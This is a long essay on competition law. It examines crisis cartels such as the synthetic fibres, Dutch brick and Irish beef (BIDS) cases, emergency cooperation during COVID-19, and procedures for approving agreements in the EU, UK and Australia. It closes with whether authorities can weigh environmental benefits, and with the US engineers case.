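Suppose ten brick factories can each make 10 million bricks a year, but demand has fallen permanently to 70 million a year. Each factory costs €1 million a year to keep open, plus 20 cents for every brick it makes. If all ten share the demand equally, each has fixed costs of about 14 cents a brick. If three close and the other seven run at full capacity, fixed costs fall to 10 cents a brick and the industry saves €3 million a year.

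No owner wants to be one of the three that close. All ten cut prices to keep their kilns busy, and at 25 cents a brick each loses €650,000 a year. This goes on until enough of them close, and those may not be the least efficient. A modern works with large debts may go bankrupt before an old one whose parent company can cover its losses. *Should Crisis Cartels Exist amid Crises?* (2010), an article in the *Antitrust Bulletin*, uses this argument to defend agreements to cut capacity. With an agreement, seven of the works can pay the other three to close immediately.

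Buyers would then lose the low prices. At 30 cents a brick, which just covers the costs of a works running at full capacity, they would pay €3.5 million more a year for 70 million bricks. If bankruptcies would have raised the price to 30 cents three years later anyway, the agreement would cost buyers €10.5 million in total. It would pass the fair-share test only if buyers recovered that loss later. If bankruptcies would have closed the wrong works and left buyers paying 32 cents in the long run, the agreement would save them €1.4 million a year from the fourth year. They would need seven and a half years of those savings to recover their loss, even without discounting. The firms would have to prove which works would have failed without the agreement, and when.

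Orderly closures may also help workers, since a planned closure leaves time for retraining, but the fair-share test gives this no weight.

### Synthetic fibres, bricks and steel

The makers of synthetic fibres, such as nylon and polyester, spent about ten years trying to get a crisis cartel approved. The ten largest polyester makers applied for one in 1972, but the Commission refused, according to *A European Structural Crisis Cartel as Solution to a Sectoral Depression?* In 1978 the producers agreed to cut surplus capacity anyway, but the agreement met with objections, according to a minister's account in Hansard, the record of the UK Parliament (1980). An MP said in 1980 that the producers had agreed on capacity limits and on fines for exceeding them. The minister could not predict how this would affect prices (Hansard, 1980).

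The Commission exempted a narrower agreement in 1984. Hansard's *Synthetic fibres agreement* (1983) records that ten producers would cut capacity by about 480,000 tonnes from its 1979–80 level by mid-1986, and that an independent agency would monitor the cuts. The agreement dealt only with capacity and did not regulate trade between the companies or guarantee any of them a share of future growth.

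The British companies had already closed enough plants since 1979–80 to meet their obligations, perhaps because they expected an agreement or because the plants were losing money. If losses were the reason, the agreement added nothing in Britain, and under today's guidelines the companies could not count those closures as a benefit. The Commission was less demanding in 1984, reasoning that a healthier industry would eventually supply buyers and that coordination would soften the social effects of the closures. That reasoning could justify almost any agreement that makes an industry profitable again.

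In April 1994 the Commission also exempted an agreement between Dutch brickmakers to reduce overcapacity. Konrad (2002), a member of the European Parliament, alleged in the written question *Anticompetitive forming of a cartel within the Netherlands brick industry* that the exemption covered only common bricks but the industry applied it to more expensive facing bricks too. He also complained of dramatic price rises, a market dominated by a few companies, and boycotts of outsiders. These allegations were not findings, and higher prices alone would not prove that the brickmakers had abused the exemption, because closing plants in a glut tends to raise prices even if the firms do nothing else. Using the exemption for another product would have been a breach, but someone would have had to check the firms' conduct after the decision to detect it.

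In 1993, steel had its own competition rules under the Coal and Steel Treaty. In a decision that December, the European Commission allowed steel companies to finance each other's closures voluntarily. They had to notify the Commission of each closure programme, with details of the plant, and in principle close the plant by the end of 1994. They could still invest in new technology if this did not increase overall capacity.

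The steel plan failed to deliver the cuts of at least 19 million tonnes that the Commission wanted, so the Commission planned to end most of the support for restructuring (Hansard (1994)). The Independent reported that governments had nevertheless paid out the state aid in many cases. Any crisis cartel faces this problem, because each company gains most if its rivals close their plants while it keeps its own, and a subsidy helps it hold out. Official supervision does not force companies to make cuts, though it can stop them from cutting too much.

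### The Irish beef case

Ireland's beef processors, which slaughter cattle and debone the meat, had too much capacity for two main reasons, according to *Opinion of Advocate General Trstenjak* (Trstenjak, 2008), the independent advice given to the Court before its ruling. Generous support had encouraged them to build plants regardless of demand, and farmers had begun to send their cattle for slaughter more evenly over the year.

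In 1998 consultants working for the government and the industry recommended reducing the number of processors from 20 to between four and six. They estimated that this would save 18 million Irish pounds (about €23 million), and that further efficiency measures could save another 14 million (about €18 million). A task force set up by the agriculture minister reached similar conclusions in 1999.

The ten main processors, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) in May 2002. Overcapacity was about 32% even at the busiest time of year. BIDS planned to remove about 25% of the industry's capacity, equivalent to 420,000 cattle a year. The European Court of Justice's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008) sets out what companies that left the industry had to promise in return for compensation:

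- They would put their plants out of use, or sell the equipment only abroad or to the remaining processors as spares and back-up.
- They would not process beef on the same land for five years.
- They would not compete in Irish beef processing for two years.

The companies that stayed would pay for this through a levy of €2 on each animal up to their usual volume and €11 on each animal above it. A processor that usually handled 100,000 cattle and increased this to 110,000 would pay €200,000 plus €110,000. BIDS argued that the €11 was the price of taking over the departing companies' customers. But it also discouraged growth because, as Trstenjak points out, a company above its usual volume would pay €9 more for an extra animal than a rival still below its usual volume.

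BIDS told the Irish Competition Authority about its plans, and in June 2003 the authority went to court to stop them. The Irish High Court ruled for BIDS in 2006. The court expected the remaining plants to handle all the cattle and did not expect prices to rise, so it found no restriction of competition. It also found that BIDS had not shown that consumers would receive a fair share of the benefits, but this would matter only if the agreement needed an exemption.

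Trstenjak called the agreement the "buying off" of competition and disagreed that steady prices made it harmless. A processor with an idle plant has a reason to cut its prices, because winning more business spreads its fixed costs over more cattle. The agreement can therefore deprive buyers of price cuts even if prices never rise.

She also thought competition would generally keep in business the processors that were most efficient or served their customers best. Defenders of crisis cartels say that bankruptcies may close the wrong plants, but BIDS did not have a convincing way to choose the right ones either. A company had to leave the industry entirely or stay, so it could not close an inefficient plant and keep its efficient one.

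In November 2008 the European Court of Justice held that the agreement restricted competition by object. Even if the processors wanted only to solve a crisis, that motive could be considered only under the exemption. Without the agreement, they would have had to compete harder or merge to become more profitable. The Court also objected to the €11 levy and to the limits on what could be done with closed plants. These limits were meant to keep new competitors out, since taking over an old plant costs much less than building one. The finding applied even though the limits lasted only a few years.

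The European Commission (2008) welcomed the judgment. Just Food quotes the Commission's statement that agreements to restrict capacity or production are "hardcore restrictions of competition which very often harm consumers".

In 2009, the Irish Supreme Court sent the case back to the High Court to decide whether BIDS met all four conditions for an exemption, according to *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*, an account by Ireland's competition authority, the CCPC. The European Commission submitted observations in 2010, only the fourth time it had intervened in this way in a national court. In January 2011, before the High Court could rule, BIDS withdrew its claim for exemption and agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs.

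The High Court's brief remark in 2006 is therefore the only judicial view on whether consumers would have received a fair share. Most of the forecast savings would have gone to the processors first, and BIDS had to show that the processors would pass enough of those savings on to their customers.

van de Walle de Ghelcke (2012), a competition lawyer, thinks such agreements can be an efficient way to deal with overcapacity. He questions whether a merger is always less restrictive, and he has a point, since companies that merge stop competing with each other altogether. But he also quotes the EU's own warning to the OECD that a defence under Article 101(3) would be "very difficult". He notes that the older exemptions date from the time when companies notified their agreements to the Commission, so they may no longer be a reliable guide.

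A crisis can still reduce a fine. French farmers' and slaughterers' federations agreed to suspend beef imports and fix minimum prices for some cattle, according to papers in their appeal to the European Court of Justice. The Commission fined them in 2003 but reduced the fines by 60% because of conditions in the industry. The Cattle Site's *Commission Welcomes Judgment in French Beef Case* reports that a lower EU court raised the reduction to 70%.

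### Emergency cooperation during COVID-19

Oxera's *Crisis cartels* (2021) explains that recessions usually leave industries with too much capacity, but the start of the pandemic also brought shortages. Airlines and hotels lost much of their business, while makers of products such as hand sanitiser could not keep up with demand.

On 8 April 2020 the Commission published a Temporary Framework for cooperation on scarce essential products and services. The cooperation had to be necessary to increase output in the most efficient way, last only as long as the shortage or the risk of one, and go no further than strictly necessary. Companies also had to keep records of what they agreed and exchanged.

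On the same day, the Commission sent a comfort letter, a written assurance about a particular project, to Medicines for Europe, which represents makers of generic drugs. The letter covered cooperation to prevent shortages of hospital medicines for COVID-19 patients. Manufacturers outside the association could also take part. Participants could exchange only the information needed to prevent shortages, and could not discuss prices. For example, if two factories both planned to make the same sedative while nobody planned to make enough of a muscle relaxant that hospitals also needed, the companies could compare production plans and stocks so that one factory could switch. The Commission withdrew the framework in October 2022.

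In the UK, ministers went further and temporarily excluded certain agreements from the competition rules. One order let supermarkets coordinate on matters such as stocks, staff and deliveries, but not share information about prices or costs. When cafés and restaurants closed and dairies had milk they could not sell, another order let the dairies temporarily reduce production together or find spare capacity to turn the milk into other products.

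In the US, the Department of Justice used business review letters, in which it states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. According to Singh in *ProMarket*, it issued several to medical suppliers that wanted to speed up the production and distribution of protective equipment and medicines. Such a letter does not rule out a later case but makes one much less likely. A British exclusion order gave companies firmer protection because it changed the law that applied to them.

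It is hard to measure how much these schemes helped. Factories also expanded on their own, and demand for hospital medicines fell when fewer patients needed intensive care, so the end of a shortage does not prove that cooperation ended it. No major cartel case has come out of the schemes so far, but this is weak evidence that nobody misused them, because cartels can stay hidden for years. The carmakers' recycling cartel began in 2002, and Mercedes-Benz reported it only in 2019.

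### Suspending competition law across an economy

The US tried something much broader during the Great Depression. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write codes that were exempt from antitrust law if they accepted higher wages and collective bargaining. These codes often limited price competition or output. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1935.

Cole and Ohanian (2004), in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, argue that the policy of letting firms collude if they paid high wages slowed the recovery. They believe collusion and high wages continued after 1935 because the government did little to enforce antitrust law and new legislation strengthened unions. They compare a model of a competitive economy with one that includes these policies, and find that the policies account for about 60% of the gap between actual output and its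 earlier trend in the later 1930s. Most of the damage in the model comes from linking collusion to high wages, not from collusion alone, so the result does not transfer directly to an agreement that only closes plants.

*Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (Eggertsson, 2012) reaches the opposite conclusion. When prices fall by 5% a year, a borrower who pays no interest still repays money that buys 5% more, so people put off spending. If the codes made people expect stable prices, borrowing became cheaper in real terms and spending rose. Both studies rely on models of the whole economy, and they disagree about which effect was stronger. Eggertsson's argument gives little support to a crisis cartel in a single industry. Higher brick prices barely affect the general price level, and the benefit he describes also depends on interest rates near zero.

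### What separated the approved agreements from the rejected ones

| Agreement | Problem | What the firms planned | Who supervised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fibres | Surplus | Close 480,000 tonnes of capacity by mid-1986 | An independent agency | Exempted in 1984 |
| Steel | Surplus | Pay for each other's closures by the end of 1994 | The Commission | Allowed, but too few plants closed |
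| Irish beef | Surplus | Pay competitors to leave the industry | BIDS itself | Restriction by object; exemption claim withdrawn |
| French beef | Depressed market | Fix minimum prices and suspend imports | The federations | Fined |
| Hospital medicines | Shortage | Coordinate production and stocks | The Commission | Comfort letter in 2020 |
| British milk | Surplus | Cut output temporarily or use spare capacity | The government | Excluded by order in 2020 |

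Cooperation is easiest to justify in a shortage, because companies that produce more help buyers who would otherwise go without. In a surplus, buyers benefit from low prices, which the companies want to end. But this difference does not explain every result, since the fibre makers got their exemption and the dairies got their order during surpluses.

The time limit mattered in the dairies' case because cows kept producing milk while cafés were closed, and the industry needed a use for it only until they reopened. The dairies could then return to normal. BIDS, by contrast, wanted competitors to leave permanently. Its two-year and five-year limits applied only to the restrictions on companies that left, so the remaining companies would have had fewer rivals long after those limits expired.

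Official encouragement does not protect firms that remain free to decide for themselves, so it did not protect the Irish processors. The British dairies, however, had a formal exclusion.

The timing of the fibre and brick exemptions may matter as much as anything else about them, because the Commission granted both well before it issued its 2004 guidelines. Under those guidelines, a fibre maker today would have to show how much buyers gained from the plant closures.

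## Should agreements be authorised in advance, with public consultation?

In 1984 the synthetic fibre makers had to persuade the Commission to grant them an exemption. Today they would assess the agreement themselves, and their customers might learn of it only when prices rose. The Treaty's four conditions have not changed since, but how well they protect people depends partly on who applies them and who can comment before the decision.

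### Notification and its backlog

The Council of the European Economic Community's *Regulation No 17* (1962) set up the older system. With a few exceptions, firms that wanted an exemption had to notify their agreement to the Commission, and only the Commission could grant one. An exemption ran for a fixed period and could carry conditions. The Commission could revoke an exemption if the facts changed, and could do so retroactively if the firms had misled the Commission or broken a condition.

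While firms waited for a decision, the Commission also could not fine them for anything they had described in the notification, unless it had warned them after an initial review that an exemption was not justified.

Before granting an exemption, the Commission had to publish a summary of the notification and give interested third parties at least a month to comment. A builder who bought bricks, for example, could object to an agreement between brickmakers.

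The notification procedure soon broke down. By 1967 the European Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases, according to its *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999), whose title uses the old numbers of Articles 101 and 102. From the early 1970s, officials sent comfort letters instead of taking formal decisions, and in the late 1990s they sent 150 to 200 a year. Block exemptions considerably reduced the number of new notifications, but by then the Commission closed over 90% of notifications informally, by sending a letter or filing them away.

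The Commission saved time with comfort letters mainly by leaving out public consultation. It rarely published a notice before sending one, so customers and other outsiders usually had no chance to comment. The letters also did not bind national courts, so firms got less certainty than the regulation was meant to give them.

The European Commission also argued that notification caught few offenders. In more than 35 years, it had prohibited only nine notified agreements that nobody had complained about. Firms that secretly fix prices do not notify their agreements. But the figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because some firms may have dropped unlawful clauses before notifying, or changed them during the Commission's review. It also leaves out agreements that the Commission prohibited after a complaint, and a published notice may have prompted some of those complaints.

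Some firms used notification to obstruct other authorities. National authorities lost their power to act once the Commission opened a procedure, so a firm facing action from its national authority could notify its agreement to the Commission and hope for a delay. The Commission also had little time to look for cartels. Only 13% of its new cases between 1988 and 1998 were investigations it started itself.

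### Self-assessment and silence

Regulation 1/2003 ended the queue for approval by making a prior decision unnecessary. It also removed the opportunity for a hearing, since firms that assess their own agreement do not have to publish it or consult anyone. People with a legitimate interest can complain to the Commission, but only if they know about the agreement. The manufacturer of the soap makers' old ingredient, for example, might learn of their agreement only when the orders stopped.

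The Council of the European Union left the Commission one formal way to approve an agreement. Under Article 10 of the regulation, the Commission may decide on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply, if the public interest requires it. By October 2022 it had apparently never done so, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance* (2022). National authorities that find nothing wrong can decide only that they have no grounds for action.

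### The Commission's guidance letters

Since 2004, firms have also been able to ask the European Commission for informal guidance, but the Commission interpreted its conditions so strictly that it hardly ever gave any before the COVID-19 letters. It relaxed those conditions in its *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022).

A firm can now ask the Commission about an agreement it has made or is at an advanced stage of planning. The question must be one that existing law and guidance do not clearly answer. A public answer must also be useful, for instance because the product matters to consumers, the investment is large or other firms are likely to make similar agreements. The Commission may decline to answer even if a request meets these conditions.

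The applicants provide the facts and their own legal analysis. The Commission may consult national authorities, but it asks other parties for information only in exceptional cases. It sets itself no deadline. It publishes the letter, without business secrets, after it has answered.

A guidance letter does not bind national authorities or courts, and the Commission can still investigate the agreement later. But in principle it will not fine applicants who gave it accurate information and relied on the letter in good faith. Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* overstates the difference between the Commission and the Dutch authority on fines. The Dutch authority promises not to fine initiatives it has informally approved, and the Commission's 2022 notice contains much the same promise.

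Asking the European Commission about an agreement carries some risk, because even if a firm withdraws its request, the Commission keeps the information and can use it to open a case. Firms with the most doubtful agreements therefore have the most reason not to ask.

Ünekbas (2022), in *The Revised Informal Guidance Regime Brings Little to the Table*, was sceptical of the Commission's new notice on informal guidance. The Commission issued no guidance letters under the notice for nearly three years, then issued two on 9 July 2025.

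One concerned a group of companies that wanted to negotiate patent licences together. According to Linklaters' *New EU guidance automotive players can collectively negotiate licenses*, they were BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and ThyssenKrupp. The first three had also taken part in the cartel on exhaust cleaning. The patents are "standard essential", which means that any product that follows a given technical standard, such as 5G or Wi-Fi, has to use them.

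Claude, Fearns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Coordination Between Competitors Sustainable Under EU Antitrust Law?* that the Commission concluded the group did not restrict competition by object and was unlikely to do so by effect. Naydenova (2025) sets out the reasons in *First Informal Guidance Letters On Sustainability-Related Agreements*. The members account for less than 15% of the market for the licences. They have more than 15% of the market in which they sell, but licences cost little compared with a car. If a licence costs €15 and the car €30,000, even a large discount on the licence barely affects the car's price. Other companies in the industry can join, patent holders can refuse to negotiate with the group or walk away, and the members must limit what they tell each other.

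The Commission also expected easier licensing of digital technology to help with decarbonisation. This benefit is rather remote, but the conclusion did not depend on it.

Patent holders, as suppliers, stand to lose from lower fees. ip fray's *EU Commission issues comfort letter to Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group*, a trade-site article critical of the letter, reports that patent holders doubt the group is necessary. It adds that carmakers face hardly any litigation over mobile technology, because most of the industry already has licences through the Avanci patent pool. The notice gave patent holders no right to put their doubts to the Commission before it issued the letter.

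The other letter concerned the vehicles that lift and move containers around ports, many of which run on diesel. Electric ones cost more, and one supplier's chargers do not work with another's vehicles. In December 2024 APM Terminals, part of the shipping group Maersk, asked whether it and several other port operators could pool some of their orders and agree on minimum technical requirements (A&L Goodbody, *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law*, 2025). Suppliers would then know roughly how many orders for electric vehicles to expect, and ports could use the same chargers for all of them.

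The Commission had no objection provided that each operator remains free to buy on its own, the operators cap the volume they buy together, and they exchange only the sensitive information they need. The cap protects vehicle makers, who could otherwise face a single buyer for most of their sales.

According to Naydenova, each letter took six to seven months. The Commission did not publish the text of the ports letter until 3 September, eight weeks after issuing it (MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025)).

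The letters are certainly useful to other joint buyers, and Naydenova thinks they have proved the sceptics wrong. But there have been only two in three years, and neither is about an agreement that makes buyers pay more for a cleaner product. The carmakers' group needed no exemption, so the Commission did not have to decide what a fair share would be, and companies with harder cases still have no example to follow.

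### The UK's open door

The UK authority, the CMA, accepts more kinds of applicant. Under its open-door policy, charities, trade associations and other non-governmental organisations, as well as businesses, can ask for informal guidance on environmental agreements. This suits agreements that a charity designs and companies then join.

The Fairtrade Foundation received the first opinion, in December 2023. Its Shared Impact Initiative covers bananas, coffee and cocoa, and aims to give growers enough security to invest in less harmful farming methods (CMA, 2023). British retailers commit to buying a minimum extra volume from a pool of Fairtrade producers on long-term contracts, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. For example, a grower who knows she can sell her crop for the next five years can more easily borrow to plant shade trees.

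The CMA did not expect the retailers' plan to harm competition. It accepted that the plan did not affect price or the other main parameters of competition and did not cover an appreciable share of the market (ThoughtLeaders4 Competition Magazine's *The CMA's Open-Door Policy on Green Agreements* (2024)). It therefore did not need to weigh benefits to growers against harm to shoppers.

In its WWF-UK opinion of March 2024, the CMA considered benefits and also suppliers, who would have to set the climate targets. It told the supermarkets to take suppliers' feedback into account and to return to the CMA if they received credible evidence of significant problems, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA publishes informal guidance on WWF-UK climate change agreement* (2024). This is better than ignoring suppliers, but a small vegetable grower may not want to complain to the supermarket that buys most of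 her vegetables, and would probably speak more freely to the CMA.

The CMA promises not to fine firms for an agreement they discussed with it in advance if it raised no concerns, or if they dealt with the concerns it raised. Firms lose this protection if they withheld relevant information. As in the EU, customers can still sue even if the authority has given an opinion on the agreement.

### Authorisation in Australia

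Australia has kept the kind of procedure that the EU abandoned. Firms can ask the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) to authorise an agreement that might otherwise be illegal, even one on prices. The ACCC's *Guidelines for Authorisation of Conduct (non-merger)* (2017) set out the main steps:

1. The firms apply, usually after an informal discussion with the ACCC. They must supply their evidence and a version of the application that the ACCC can publish.
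2. The ACCC puts the application on a public register. Firms can ask it to leave out confidential information.
3. It consults interested parties, such as customers, suppliers and rivals, who can make written submissions. It may also ask the applicants for more information.
4. It publishes a draft determination, so everyone can see which arguments it accepts before it decides.
5. The applicants or an interested party can call a conference to discuss the draft. Written submissions can follow.
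6. The ACCC makes its final determination, normally within six months of the application. Legal protection starts only when the authorisation takes effect.

The ACCC can attach conditions, such as requiring the firms to report each year on what they have recycled. It generally authorises an agreement for a fixed number of years, after which the firms must apply again. It can revoke an authorisation earlier if circumstances change materially. Applicants and others with a sufficient interest can ask the Australian Competition Tribunal to review the decision.

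The test is also different, because buyers do not have to break even. Australian Competition Law's *Authorisation and notification* explains that the ACCC may authorise most conduct if it would not substantially lessen competition, or if the likely public benefit outweighs the likely detriment. Only the second reason is available for price fixing and other conduct that is illegal in itself.

This can change the result in both directions. The detergent agreement, which cost buyers €2,000 a week and saved people along a distant river €3,000 a week in damage, fails in the EU if the buyers would pay nothing for a cleaner river. If everyone concerned lived in Australia, the ACCC could authorise it, because the public would be €1,000 a week better off. The soap makers' agreement, which left buyers €10 million better off but cost a factory's owners and workers €15 million, passes in the EU. In Australia,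 the owners and workers could make a submission, and the ACCC could count their loss as a detriment.

The ACCC has encouraged firms to use the procedure for environmental projects. When it consulted on a draft guide, its acting chair, Mick Keogh, said the ACCC had "a clear legal mandate to take sustainability benefits into account" (Gilbert + Tobin's *ACCC consults draft guidance sustainability collaborations*).

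### The procedures side by side

| | EU until 2004 | EU today | UK open door | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Firms had to justify an exemption | Firms must justify an exemption once someone shows a restriction | As in the EU | Applicants must satisfy the ACCC |
| Whose interests count | Consumers, and sometimes society at large | Buyers | Buyers, or all UK consumers for climate benefits | The public |
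| Who may speak beforehand | Anyone interested, but rarely before a comfort letter | Nobody has a right to; the Commission may ask others before a guidance letter | Nobody has a right to | Anyone interested, before and after the draft |
| Duration | A fixed period for an exemption | As long as the agreement meets the conditions | As long as the facts stay the same | Usually a fixed period |
| Legal effect | An exemption made the agreement lawful; a comfort letter did not bind courts | A guidance letter protects against Commission fines, in principle | An opinion protects against CMA fines | Authorisation protects against the ACCC and private claims |
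| Later review | Renewal, revocation or a court challenge | An authority or court can examine the agreement at any time | The CMA can reopen the matter, and customers can sue | Tribunal review, revocation or a new application |

### Is a public hearing worth the delay?

The main advantage of the Australian procedure is that people who stand to lose can comment while the firms can still change the agreement. The soap factory could ask for another year of orders, and the ACCC could make this a condition of authorisation. In the EU, the factory would have to bring a complaint after losing its customers and argue that competition had suffered.

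Requiring authorisation in advance also delays good agreements. The Business Council of Australia used its *Submission lodged on the ACCC's guidelines on misuse of market power provision* to ask for a fast-track procedure for some kinds of conduct. Suppose firms plan 100 agreements. Ninety would each bring the public €1 million a year, while ten would each do €3 million of harm a year for three years before anyone stopped them. A review that delayed the good agreements by six months would cost the public €45 million, but it would save €90 million if it blocked all ten bad ones.

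The calculation depends on whether firms with bad agreements apply. If the firms behind five of the ten bad agreements do not, the review saves only €45 million and the public gains nothing overall. This possibility is the strongest reason to take the Commission's nine prohibitions seriously, despite the doubts about that figure. Making applications compulsory would not help much, because secret cartels already break the law and would break this rule too.

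A public hearing also favours people with enough at stake to attend. The detergent cartel earned three firms €1,600 a week, while its 1,000 customers lost an average of €1.80 each. The firms can afford a lawyer and an economist, but hardly any customer will write to an authority over €1.80. Consumer organisations with enough staff can speak for customers. Rivals are more likely to attend, but they may object to an agreement because it would make the applicants more efficient.

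Every authority depends heavily on information from the applicants, because they know their own costs best. The European Commission in principle assesses a request on the information in it, and any letter it issues in response stops applying if that information turns out to be materially wrong. In Australia, knowingly giving false information is an offence, and the ACCC says it is likely to give less weight to claims without supporting evidence. These rules discourage lying, but applicants can still submit optimistic forecasts without lying.

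A public register is a better check on forecasts. If the soap makers claim that the clean ingredient adds 10 cents to the cost of a bar, a chemical company can reply that it would sell them the ingredient for 6 cents. But the register cannot include each maker's full costs and investment plans, because the makers could use them to coordinate their prices. The authority therefore has to withhold some of the figures that outsiders would most need to check, or show them only to the outsiders' lawyers and economists.

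Advance approval is most valuable when an agreement is hard to reverse. In its 1999 White Paper, the European Commission wanted to keep compulsory approval for one category, joint production ventures with large investments, because the companies would be difficult to separate afterwards. The same reasoning applies to the Dutch coal plants and the Irish meat plants, since a court that rules against a closure after three years cannot easily reverse it. Six months of consultation would be easier to justify for these closures than for a living-wage label on fruit, which the traders could drop if an authority later objected.

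## Are competition authorities fit to judge public benefits?

The authority might have learned more about electricity prices and air pollution from a public hearing on the Dutch coal plants, but a hearing could not have settled whether electricity users ought to pay for benefits to other people. An authority can acquire the competence to measure a benefit by asking the right experts, but the legitimacy to decide who should pay for it is harder to acquire. Suppose everyone agrees that the detergent makers' cleaner ingredient costs buyers €2,000 a week and spares people along a distant river €3,000 of damage. It is still unclear why unelected officials should make the buyers pay.

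Competition authorities often don't have to weigh environmental benefits against harm to competition. Galli and Santoni distinguish between using competition law as a sword, against collusion that harms the environment, and as a shield, for agreements that help the environment but restrict competition. For example, the truck makers in a 2016 cartel case had colluded on prices, on the timing of cleaner engine technology and on passing on its cost. The Commission could punish them without valuing clean air, because the cartel harmed both competition and the environment. Doubts about authorities' competence and legitimacy mostly concern the use of competition law as a shield.

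### Can an authority measure the benefit?

Competition authorities employ mainly lawyers and economists, who are not experts on the environment or animal welfare. They therefore rely on outside figures, as the Dutch authority (ACM) did when it priced the coal plants' emissions. Such figures can go out of date within a few years, as the ACM's value for nitrogen oxides did. They may also measure the wrong thing, such as the cost of staying under a national pollution ceiling instead of the damage to people's lungs.

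Outside experts can fill some of the gaps, as a research institute did when it forecast electricity prices for the ACM. Environmental agencies could do the same for pollution, but they have no regular role in the Commission's procedure for informal guidance. Where no official figure exists, an authority can commission a survey, as the ACM did for chicken, though the respondents may know less about the subject than the officials.

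When the data are too poor to estimate a benefit, the authority usually counts it as zero, because the firms bear the burden of proof. The ACM, for example, gave no value to the chance that the EU would later tighten emissions trading. Zero was also an estimate, and it looks too low after the 2018 reform. This apparent caution can deprive people of the benefits the agreement would have brought.

These are real weaknesses, but competition authorities already make predictions that are just as uncertain, such as whether a merger will slow research on a new drug. They are also better able than an environmental agency to judge what the firms would have done without the agreement. An ecologist can estimate what a kilogram of the old ingredient does to a river, but her expertise doesn't help her judge whether the soap makers would have dropped it anyway.

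### The duty to protect the environment

Supporters of a wider test argue that authorities have the legitimacy to count environmental benefits because in doing so they follow the Treaties rather than invent policy. Article 11 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to integrate environmental protection "into the definition and implementation" of its policies and activities. According to Galli and Santoni, this binds the Commission and national authorities when they apply Article 101, so they may not treat the environment as irrelevant. Galli and Santoni cite Kingston's *Greening EU Competition Law and Policy* (2012) and an article by Pitsos (2026), among other works, on Article 11 as a foundation for greener competition law. Pitsos thinks that an authority with a strict consumer welfare standard risks breaching Article 11.

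A related argument is that Article 101(3) has always had room for public policy. In his doctoral thesis, *Article 81* (the article's old number), Townley (2005) argues that public policy is still relevant to Article 101, although the Commission and the lower EU court had said that consumer welfare was its only objective. The Commission's washing machine decision supports him, because the Commission thought then that environmental benefits alone would give users a fair share. Monti and Mulder (2017) also favour a broader reading of Article 101(3), according to Pihl's (2025) master's thesis, *A New ‘Green’ Era for the EU*.

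Article 11 does not specify how much buyers should pay for a cleaner environment. The Commission can argue that it already complies, since it counts cleaner air as a benefit to the buyers who breathe it. Other articles impose similar duties concerning employment and health (Article 9) and animal welfare (Article 13). These duties can conflict. If the soap makers agree to drop an ingredient that harms a river, and a factory closes as a result, Article 11 is a reason to allow the agreement but Article 9 is a reason to hesitate. Neither article specifies how much weight the authority should give to the river or the jobs.

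The duty matters more where an authority already has discretion. Galli and Santoni say the Treaty's environmental principles, such as "the polluter pays", are relevant when authorities set priorities or design remedies, but do not determine the outcome of individual cases. The ACM's policy of leaving certain environmental agreements alone is a choice about priorities.

### The case for efficiency alone

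Okeoghene Odudu and some other scholars think the exemption covers only economic efficiency. On this view, a process that makes the same soap from fewer materials can count as "technical or economic progress", but a cleaner river cannot count merely because it benefits the public. The wording fits this reading fairly well, though "progress" is vague enough to fit the wider reading too.

A stronger argument for the narrow view concerns who applies Article 101(3). Until 2004 only the Commission could grant an exemption, and its members answer to the European Parliament. Now every national court can apply the article. Under a wide test, judges in Lisbon and Vienna could value the same river differently, and voters could remove neither. The firms would also have a good deal of influence because they choose which agreements to make, which was Don's worry about the coal plants.

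Parliaments give unelected bodies difficult decisions. The law requires a medicines regulator, for example, to decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its side effects. But Article 101(3) doesn't mention benefits to outsiders and refers only to a fair share for consumers. Austria's legislature decided by statute that buyers need not be fully compensated for certain environmental agreements, while the ACM made a similar choice itself in an enforcement policy. The Austrian approach is easier to defend because the legislature made the choice, even if both approaches allow the same agreements.

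### The engineers who would not quote a price

American courts leave such choices to Congress. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to compete for work on price. A client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before hearing a price. The client could then negotiate the fee and approach another engineer if they couldn't agree.

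The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do careless work and so endanger the public, and that low fees make buildings more expensive because a wasteful design takes less effort than an efficient one. The second argument had some merit. Engineers' fees were about 5% of construction costs, while their work determined 50% to 80% of those costs. On a $10 million building, a client who negotiated 10% off the fee would save $50,000. If the cheaper engineer's design then wasted just 1% of the costs it determined, the client would lose $50,000 to $80,000.

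The trial court had made no finding on whether price competition led to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court held that none was needed. Under the rule of reason, a court considers only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The ban could protect the public as the society claimed only if it kept fees up, so the safety defence confirmed that the ban restricted competition. The Court accepted that a client may well decide that a careful engineer is worth a higher fee, but held that engineers may not agree to make that decision for all clients. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also kill people if badly made, and the Court said that exceptions for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

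An industry that thinks competition does harm therefore has to persuade Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court listed some that had done so, including farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers. Congress had also told the federal government to choose engineers by a method much like the society's, but the Court said that one buyer's decision not to seek lower prices does not entitle sellers to impose that choice on all other buyers.

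Five of the eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part supported this reasoning in full. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed in his opinion that the ban was illegal but wanted to leave open whether courts could ever count other benefits when applying the rule of reason to a profession. The EU's Court of Justice later took a similar approach to the Dutch Bar in *Wouters*. The engineers would probably lose in the EU as well, because a ban on comparing prices looks very much like a restriction by object.

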